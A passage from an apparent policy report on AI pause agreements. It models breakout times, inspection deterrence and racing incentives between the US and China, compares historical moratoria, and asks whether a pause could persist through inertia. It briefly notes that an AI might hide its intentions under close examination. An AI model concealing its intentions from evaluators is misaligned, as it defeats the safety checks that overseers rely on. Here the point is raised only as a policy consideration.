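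Whether this is good enough depends on how much computing a decisive advance needs. At the rate used earlier for MIRI's draft treaty, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would prohibit only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and a run of that size would take the same cluster more than three years. The LessWrong author replied to the commenter that the danger lies at a level of capability rather than of computing power. As methods improve, a cluster too small to find may eventually be large enough to produce a decisive advance.

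### How long a secret advance takes

The chance that a breakout succeeds depends on how long it takes and how soon the other side finds out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses both times to model a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to test proposals such as Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause AI development from 2035 to 2040.

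The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research continues at a constant speed, then

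catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress at first, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lag. A follower six months behind would need about 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the follower's research speed and diffusion rate to it, so it is an assumption rather than a finding.

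While both countries respect a pause, the capability gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts later therefore begins from the same capability but runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.61 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two. After two years in which both countries kept the agreement, the leader would have less than half its original time to respond.

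### What cheating is worth

Gan gives each country four possible payoffs. They are the numbers in the example at the start of this section, but here each covers the whole outcome rather than one year. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4. If both countries pause or both develop AI, each expects half of that control. Catastrophe destroys everything of value, and its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

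| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other does not answer in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

With these payoffs, the commenter's argument about self-destruction would succeed only if a lone advance carried at least a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe, instead of 20. At 34 per cent, the advance would be worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.5, and a country would gain nothing by breaking out, even if it was sure that nobody would catch it.

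At 20 per cent, the countries need monitoring. Its intensity, m, is the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme, in findings per month. If the response window is w months, they discover the programme in time with probability 1 − e^(−m × w). The other country then restarts development, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat falls back from 3.2 to 1.0. Compliance is the better choice if

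e^(−m × w) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−m × w)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

which requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. This is light monitoring. Inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and would have only a 32 per cent chance of doing so within the window.

At this minimum, a country that broke out would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. The threat still deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, because even a one-in-three chance of ending up in a race makes cheating unattractive. It would not stop a government that wanted control more than Gan supposes or thought its programme was unusually well hidden.

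### What monitoring is worth

Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, and Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times the level of monitoring, m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The deterrence condition then requires a window of at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months after the pause has lasted 18.9 months.

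| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After two years, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost so much that each country would prefer to race, an outcome worth 1.0. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

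The participation limit also prevents the countries from spending enough on monitoring to make detection nearly certain. Even if each spent its whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring at the start of the pause, a breakout would still have a 51 per cent chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent on the same budget, monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much.

Gan varies some of the assumptions and finds that the date moves a good deal.

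| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The example assumes a three-year pause, so a breakout begun at month 31.8 or later could not succeed before the pause ended on schedule. The table omits a freeze on chip production, but the model implies that a freeze would be powerful. In the model, only growth in computing power shortens the window, so the window would stop shrinking if both countries' chip stocks stopped growing. In practice, better methods could still shorten it.

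The agreement requires the safety research in the last row. The follower must do as much of it as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulations, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during and after a three-year pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. Each country is then slightly less tempted to cheat and monitoring is worth slightly more, which together shorten the window they need from 6.89 months to 5.44. Each percentage point off the risk adds about two months. The benefit remains unless checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

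### Why near-equals have less time

A follower that depends on the leader's ideas slows down as it catches up, while one that relies on its own research keeps its speed and gets faster as its stock of chips grows. Gan keeps the six-month lag and changes only the source of the follower's progress. If diffusion of the leader's ideas supplies 61 per cent of that progress at first, instead of 81, catching up takes 9.1 months and the pause can hold until month 8.0. At 41 per cent, catching up takes 7.6 months and the pause can hold until month 2.5. With no diffusion, the follower catches up in six months, and the agreement can't work even at the start.

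A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But if monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months and could at least begin a pause.

The baseline follower does its own research as if it had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. A government that gathered its companies' chips into a secret national programme could well do better, which would make the estimate of 18.9 months too optimistic.

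If the two countries have equal capabilities, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. The response window is then zero unless a small lead is harmless. Gan therefore asks how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. If it must equal the first 12 months of progress at full speed, the window after d months of pause is

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12))

which is 12 months at the start, 7.02 after one year and 3.86 after two. The pause can then hold until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, it can never hold, and if the cheat needs an 18-month lead, it can hold until month 22.8.

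The leader might cheat as well. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but the leader would presumably accumulate chips too. If the leader needs a 12-month lead to break out, growing computing power again brings the last date forward, to month 12.4.

The last month to which the pause could hold also depends on how much control each country expects to get from a race. If the leader expected 55 per cent and the follower 45, the follower would gain less from the pause and have more reason to break it, so the limit would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader expected 60 per cent, it would fall to month 2.9. If the follower expected 55 per cent and the leader 45, the pause could hold until month 25.7. Of these cases, the pause lasts longest when the follower expects more control than the leader, which is an odd expectation for a country that is well behind.

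### How far to trust the dates

Nobody has measured what survival or control is worth to a government, and Gan says that no evidence guides those numbers. The dates illustrate how the mechanism works, and they depend on how dangerous AI is. The simulated risk of catastrophe is much higher than the risk in the game. It is 80 per cent if both countries race and 2.3 per cent if both keep a three-year pause. With those figures, a country that discovered a breakout would rather wait than join a race that deadly, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable and the threat more credible, but the agreement can work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of the scenario's 75, the threat is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails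 almost at once.

The game also assumes that a country loses its position once its rival overtakes it. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full three years. The follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Breaking out then benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead to gain something lasting.

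Monitoring may be harder than Gan assumes. Inspectors in the game never raise false alarms, and both countries believe whatever the inspectors find. The cost per unit of monitoring stays the same throughout, but Koopmanschap and Barten's work suggests that it would rise if secret projects needed fewer chips. Inspections can also expose military secrets, a risk the game doesn't include.

Gan treats each review date as a separate game, so countries can't build trust by complying at one review or punish a violation at a later one. Gan notes that including these effects of repeated play could make agreement easier. Racing would remain an equilibrium either way, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too, even when monitoring is affordable and a pause would be better for both.

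### When a moratorium serves each country's own interest

Gan assumes that each country would rather advance alone than pause together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when that stops being true. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence. A country that races and gets there first has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which is ruinous for both. A country that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down but remove the risk, and it may still win later. The moratorium in this model is therefore a delay for safety, and assuming that the delay works perfectly overstates its benefits.

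A safe win is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, a country gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe is worth −C. Let L be the chance that a country loses when both make the same choice, and let σ measure how uncertain the result is. With B = 0.15/σ, a country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

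C ≥ (0.85 × W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. If governments think that losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Roussel and colleagues call this preemption. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does, an outcome they call safe harmony. In between is a game of trust, in which each will pause if it expects the other to and race if it doesn't. The formulas give these results for other cases:

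| Situation | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Mutual racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but twice as much uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but the loser keeps 30 per cent (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but the frontrunner has a 90 per cent chance of winning | 3.7 | 1.0 |

A moratorium serves both the United States and China when they fear losing control of AI, when the loser of the race keeps a good share of the benefits, and when nobody is sure that a sprint would succeed. The LessWrong essay tentatively suggests that the two countries develop AI together, which could help by reducing what a country loses by coming second.

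In the last row of the table, when C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Above 3.7, the laggard pauses too, and mutual racing is no longer stable. Equal rivals can pause at a lower level of fear than unequal ones, but their pause depends on mutual trust until C reaches 8.9. Gan's conclusion that equality makes a pause harder is about the time available to catch a cheat, which this model leaves out.

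C is the cost as governments perceive it. Roussel and colleagues argue that it has been rising. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since then. These show growing concern, but none measures whether any government fears losing control more than it wants to win. The researchers think the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

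They also acknowledge that real countries would face the decision repeatedly, and that their model treats each country as a single actor with no elections. They expect that adding more countries would make a stable moratorium less likely. If the model covered multiple periods, they expect pausing would make sense only until a further gain in safety was worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

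A pause that makes AI safer to build could become harder to keep. If safety research reduced the risk of catastrophe from racing from 15 to 5 per cent, the threshold for a stable pause between equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, so governments would have to fear catastrophe nearly twice as much to keep holding back. The commenter on the LessWrong essay foresaw that as people learn to build AI more safely, a country that defects has less reason to fear destroying itself, so the temptation to cheat could return just before the pause has achieved its purpose.

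## What happened to earlier bans and moratoria?

For nearly 27 years, the United States Congress renewed a ban on new drilling off much of the country's coast. It let the ban lapse in September 2008, after a summer of record oil prices. The International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling in the 1980s, and that ban is still in force. Unlike the drilling ban, it continues without a vote to renew it.

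### Rules that lapse unless renewed

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has since extended it five times, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now 2030. SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the government's biosafety advisers, dates the latest vote to June 2025. The lower house had approved that extension by 153 votes to 42, according to Keystone-SDA's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Its science committee had wanted only two more years, but the government asked for five.

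The reason for extending Switzerland's moratorium on genetic engineering has often been a need for more time. The Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) proposed three more years so that researchers could develop the scientific basis for a decision. By 2024, the government had postponed its draft law on plants made with newer gene-editing methods from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and then to early 2026. The lower house's Committee for Science, Education and Culture therefore proposed another extension in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024).

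Extending the moratorium has also required little sacrifice. The committee found that it had made no discernible difference to the Swiss economy. Scientists can still run laboratory work and field trials, and companies can import approved modified food and animal feed. If the moratorium lapsed, farmers would still need permits under the ordinary rules before planting modified crops. The pressure may be growing, though. Schuller (2026) reports in *Gentech* that the European Parliament wants to treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones, and that both sides in Switzerland are calling for action.

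The US Congress banned oil and gas drilling in certain offshore waters by attaching a provision, called a rider, to spending laws. The rider barred the Interior Department from spending money on oil and gas development in those waters. The first rider covered the 1982 fiscal year and the last expired on 30 September 2008, so Congress renewed the ban 26 times. *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty, 2010) notes that some areas remained closed to drilling after the ban expired.

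For much of that time, a second ban also protected the coast. President George H. W. Bush ordered it in 1990 and President Clinton extended it until 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*, a briefing for members of Congress. President George W. Bush lifted it in July 2008. Democratic leaders in Congress then stopped fighting for the rider and left it out of that autumn's spending law. The two bans had overlapped for 18 years, but they ended within three months of each other because the same oil prices had turned politicians against both.

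Oil had fallen below $40 a barrel by the end of the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*, but Congress did not bring the rider back. The renewal might well have passed if it had come up six months later.

One drilling ban did survive 2008. In 2006, Congress had passed an ordinary law closing much of the eastern Gulf of Mexico to new leases until June 2022. Its opponents would have had to pass a repeal, while the rider's opponents only had to block a renewal. The comparison is imperfect because the 2006 law was part of a compromise that opened other parts of the Gulf, which gave the oil industry less reason to attack it.

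Drilling did not begin as soon as the rider ended either, because the government first has to plan and sell leases, and companies then have to explore. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Obama administration dropped its plan to open part of the Atlantic coast. Governments therefore had time to change their minds after the ban lapsed and before its lapse could have led to an oil spill.

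A rider on trials with edited embryos has so far fared better. In December 2015, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing applications for trials that involve deliberately creating or altering a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. No such application can take effect, so nobody can legally run the trial. Congress renewed the rider for each fiscal year from 2017 to 2025. It also appears in the House of Representatives' spending bill for fiscal 2027, which FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* summarises.

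Sanford Bishop, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, removed the embryo rider from the House's bill in 2019, only months after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Nita Lowey, chair of the full committee, also disliked a blanket refusal that ignored the merits of each case. But both accepted an amendment to restore the rider. Bishop had come to see it as a safeguard until the committees in charge of health policy wrote something better. The House was still relying on the rider seven years later.

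Congress never renewed the 1994 ban on assault weapons, which expired after ten years under a sunset clause that its supporters had accepted to win votes. The ban stopped the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons, and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds, but let owners keep what they had.

The history of the US assault weapons ban shows how a default can prevail when only one chamber of Congress votes to change it. In March 1996, the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban, but the Senate never took up the bill, so the ban stayed. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's backers then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8. The House never voted on a renewal, and the ban expired on 13 September 2004.

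New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a stricter deadline. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. The treaty could not be extended again, so keeping its limits legally binding would have required a new agreement.

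The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025, Putin offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but it expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the United States has since sought visits to nuclear sites with China, whose growing arsenal New START never covered.

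### Rules that stand until changed

The whaling moratorium passed in July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. The whaling convention requires three-quarters of those voting to change catch limits, so the moratorium passed with one vote to spare. The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018) sets the commercial limit at zero for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". The commission promised to review the effects by 1990 and to consider other limits, but it set no expiry date.

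The three-quarters rule that made the moratorium on commercial whaling hard to pass now makes it hard to lift. If all 89 member governments of the International Whaling Commission voted, 67 would have to support a return to commercial whaling, and 23 could block it. At the commission's meeting in Tasmania in the autumn of 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path towards lifting the ban. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Grenada withdrew it on the last day. The rule also makes new protections hard to add. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which needed three-quarters of the votes, failed at the same meeting, as it had several times before.

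Governments that dislike the ban on commercial whaling have mostly avoided it by exempting themselves or leaving the International Whaling Commission. The whaling convention lets a government exempt itself from a new rule by objecting in time, and Norway and the Soviet Union did so. Russia inherited the Soviet exemption. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the ban. Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s, but left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Three countries still hunt whales commercially, according to Kämmerer's *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)* (2026).

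Unlike the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling, its quotas for indigenous peoples who hunt whales for food used to expire after a fixed number of years unless members renewed them. This gave other governments leverage. In May 2002, Japan and its allies blocked the bowhead quota for Alaskan and Russian hunters, and the commission restored it only at a special meeting that October. In 2018, members agreed that from 2026 these quotas would be extended automatically every six years, as long as scientists found no harm to the whales and the hunters asked for no increase. The commission still reviews the hunts, but a few governments can no longer stop them by withholding their votes.

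The Antarctic mining ban is even harder to change. It is part of a protocol that governments signed in Madrid in 1991, which took effect in January 1998. It prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research and has no expiry date, although many people believe it ends in 2048. Until then, changing it requires the agreement of every country with a vote in Antarctic affairs. After that, any of these countries can call a review conference, but lifting the ban would still require ratification by all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules on mining would have to be in place.

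The protocol also lets any country leave on two years' notice if a review conference approves a change that hasn't taken effect within three years. No country has come close to doing so, but countries have also never been much tempted to mine in Antarctica. The minerals lie under ice or stormy seas, far from customers, and companies can get the same materials more cheaply elsewhere.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 with a 25-year deadline. Its members then had to choose between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995, they extended it indefinitely without a vote. The deadline had given the countries without nuclear weapons some leverage, and they obtained several promises in return for the extension, including one to finish a treaty banning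 nuclear tests by 1996. The countries with nuclear weapons negotiated and signed that treaty, but the United States and China have never ratified it.

Although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely, members can still leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Acquiring nuclear weapons is not always permanent, though. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

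### Two moratoria on nuclear testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, as they began negotiating a ban. They had no treaty or inspectors. The United States had promised to stop for one year and extended the promise to the end of 1959. President Eisenhower then announced that the country was free to test again but would give notice first. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the Western powers did.

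France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union complained that France was testing on behalf of its allies. It resumed its own tests on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, ending a moratorium that had lasted two years and ten months. Over the next two months it exploded dozens of weapons, including the largest bomb ever tested. It had clearly prepared in secret while the talks continued. The United States carried out its first new test two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, but needed until the following spring to begin a large atmospheric series.

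In this case, the side that resumed testing first got a head start but no lasting control, because its rivals could resume too. By 1963, all three countries had agreed to a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, though they continued testing underground.

The present moratorium also began as a short one. In October 1992, Congress halted American nuclear tests for nine months. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 and 1994, and in January 1995 he extended it until a comprehensive test ban took effect. France stopped testing in 1992, resumed in 1995 under a newly elected president, and stopped for good in January 1996. China stopped that July. The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts.

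The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 188 signatures but isn't in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it and nine have not. A similar requirement for unanimity makes the Antarctic mining ban hard to remove, but here it has kept a ban from taking effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. The countries that signed have mostly kept to the moratorium on testing, even though the treaty isn't in force.

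The moratorium on nuclear testing is now under strain. In the autumn of 2025, President Trump told the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department is in charge of such tests, and that the administration's later statements did not make clear whether he meant explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

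In 2026, the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, which supports the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). If the treaty were in force, inspectors could have visited the site at short notice. In late September 2026, American officials set off an explosion under the Nevada desert, but NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the country's warheads, describes it as a chemical blast meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. As of October 2026, the United States had not carried out a nuclear test since September 1992.

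Self-interest helps explain why the United States has kept to the moratorium for so long. It has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it already has far more data than any other country. Experts told Losey (2025, *Experts*) that if it resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. A halt that preserves a leader's advantage is easier for the leader to accept and perhaps harder for followers, although China and others have accepted this one.

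### The cases compared

The table shows the position at the end of 2026, except where the available evidence stops earlier.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Renewals | How long it held | What ended or saved it | Can the act be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss moratorium on modified crops | Lapses | 5 | 21 years so far | Broad support and little cost | Partly: fields can be cleared, but pollen and seed spread |
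| US offshore drilling riders | Lapsed | 26 | Nearly 27 years, to 2008 | Record oil prices | Leases can be cancelled; a spill cannot |
| US rider on edited embryos | Lapses | At least 9 | At least 10 years | Committee restored it in 2019 | No, once a child is born |
| US assault weapons ban | Lapsed | 0 | 10 years, to 2004 | Congress did not renew it | With difficulty: guns last for decades |
| New START | Lapsed | 1, the most allowed | 15 years, to 2026 | No new treaty | Yes: countries can remove extra warheads |
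| Whaling moratorium | Stands | None needed | 40 years so far | Three-quarters rule | Only if the population recovers |
| Antarctic mining ban | Stands | None needed | 28 years so far | Unanimity rule and little demand | No, for the site that is mined |
| NPT | Stands since 1995 | 1, which removed the deadline | 56 years so far | Indefinite extension | Sometimes: South Africa disarmed |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | No binding rule | 1 by the US | 2 years 10 months | Soviet Union resumed | Testing can stop again; the knowledge remains |
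| Present nuclear test moratorium | No binding treaty | 3 by the US, the last open-ended | 34 years for the US | Fear that others would follow | As above |

All three standing rules are still in force, while three of the five with expiry dates have ended. This fits the idea that deadlines make restraint more fragile, but eight cases are weak evidence. Legislators also don't choose deadlines at random. The assault weapons ban had a deadline because it could barely pass, and a ban with so little support might have been repealed if it had been permanent. Individual cases in which the default mattered while much else stayed the same, such as the votes on assault weapons in 1996 and 2004, are better evidence.

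Renewals usually succeed. The five rules with expiry dates came up for renewal at least 43 times and survived at least 41, not counting New START's last deadline, when no extension was possible. At a failure rate of 2 in 43, a rule that needs yearly renewal would have about a 62 per cent chance of surviving ten votes, while one that needs only two renewals in the same ten years would have a 91 per cent chance.

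These percentages are a poor forecast, because 27 of the 43 decisions concerned drilling and the risk was not the same each time. The drilling rider was probably in little danger in most years but in great danger in 2008. Anyone estimating its risk in 2007 from 25 successful renewals would have thought it very safe. A long run of renewals shows that a ban can survive ordinary years, but it is much weaker evidence of how the ban will fare when what it forbids suddenly becomes more valuable. For AI, that could happen when a rival country announces a breakthrough.

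How much people stood to gain from the forbidden act seems to matter at least as much as the default. Few Swiss farmers were eager to plant modified crops, hardly any American clinics wanted to implant edited embryos, and no mining company was waiting to drill through the Antarctic ice. Oil companies and gun makers, by contrast, had customers, money and allies in Congress. A pause on advanced AI would in this way be more like the American drilling ban than the Antarctic one, since developers have already invested heavily in data centres.

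The rules still in force have also lasted partly because they can survive some defection. The whaling moratorium survived Japan's exit, and the NPT survived North Korea's, because most whales and most countries are still covered. Whaling by three countries does not cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. An AI pause cannot survive even one defection if a country that leaves can publish the weights of a dangerous model.

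### Famous cases and copyable acts

These ten cases are not a random sample of attempts at restraint. People remember the whaling ban because it lasted and the assault weapons ban because its end was controversial. They tend to forget minor rules that lapsed without a fight, such as the rider against leasing federal land for oil shale, which Congress passed for fiscal 2008 and which expired on the same day as the offshore ban without being renewed. Agreements that governments discussed but never reached are also missing. Including more rules like the oil shale rider would make yearly renewals look less reliable, while including obscure budget riders that Congress has renewed for decades without debate would make them look more reliable. Nobody seems to have counted either kind.

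The forbidden acts were also much harder to copy than software. A whaler has to find and kill each whale. An oil company needs a lease, a rig and years of work for each field, and a country that wants to learn from a nuclear test needs its own weapon and somewhere to explode it. When restraint failed in these cases, the damage usually spread slowly enough for governments to respond, and they had years to do so after the drilling rider lapsed.

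Embryo editing is a closer parallel to AI, because a small team with ordinary laboratory equipment can do it and the result is permanent. He Jiankui did it in China while the American rider was in force, which shows that one country's ban does not stop the work elsewhere. But each edited child requires a new embryo and a pregnancy, so one violation does not enable everyone else to commit thousands more.

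The closest parallel to open weights is the release of files for a 3D-printed gun. In May 2013, an American group called Defense Distributed published files for making a plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to take them down, and it complied. By then, people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies were on other websites.

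## Can a pause outlast the reasons for it?

In 1976, California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had a permanent way to dispose of radioactive waste. Fifty years later there still isn't one, and Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) reports that the state is only now reconsidering the ban. When opponents challenged it in court, the Supreme Court upheld it as a legitimate way for California to avoid economic uncertainty, according to the law article *Preemption*.

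Some people fear that a pause on AI would also last long after it had served its purpose. If rules survive through inertia, a pause may be less likely to end in any given year than it seems, but people could also lose the benefits of AI for decades.

### Why rules survive

A standing rule continues by default, so anyone who wants to end it has to get other people interested. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff summarises his study of how much this matters. It covers more than 800 policies that American states have put to referendums since 1900, all of which passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points. With margins that small, the policies that passed should otherwise be much like those that failed. After a hundred years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that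 narrowly failed.

For the policies that passed, this amounts to a hazard of about 0.2 per cent a year. Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over. Passing made less difference for policies that affected more people or had received more news coverage, and a pause on AI would probably affect more people and receive more coverage.

Another common explanation for why policies last is that they create groups with an interest in keeping them. An AI pause would employ inspectors, and it might please workers whose jobs AI threatened. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build support over time, although probably few of the policies he studied created anything like an international inspectorate.

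Officials may also expect more blame for accidents than for lost benefits. Everybody can find out who approved a reactor that melts down, but if a regulator rejects a reactor and a coal plant runs instead, nobody can tell which deaths its smoke caused. The research group AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. It suggests that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's incentives may explain its strict rules, though pressure from activists is another possible explanation.

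Even people who agree that somebody should eventually build superintelligence might keep putting it off. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, they would think "not today". Or the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so might their successors. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless a single dominant actor or an international body controlled the timing.

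### The case for expecting a long pause

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of a long de facto ban on advanced AI at between 10 and 50 per cent. The author defines such a ban as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that make advanced AI arrive more than ten years later than it otherwise would. Advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply.

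The essay describes three ways a pause could outlast the reasons for it. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after it suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that hardly anyone could afford to build it, which is roughly what happened to new American reactors.

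The author expects a temporary pause to be extended by default, because nobody currently knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so a company required to prove its system safe might be unable to do so for decades. The overhang could make governments even more reluctant to end the pause, because if everyone expects capabilities to jump when it ends, each year of waiting makes ending it more frightening.

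The essay's estimate is a judgement, and its historical examples are mixed. It lists several moratoria that scientists or governments soon lifted, including the 1974 halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. It also counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that later became law, but the Soviet Union broke it two years before the 1963 treaty. Inertia was not the only reason Germany's three-month suspension led to a nuclear phase-out. An earlier government had already adopted a phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government had reversed.

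The author doubts that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state, because almost anyone would eventually be able to afford to train AI. A commenter replied that governments would almost certainly give up the pause before accepting such a state. If so, inertia might extend a pause by a decade or two but probably wouldn't make it permanent.

### Nuclear power

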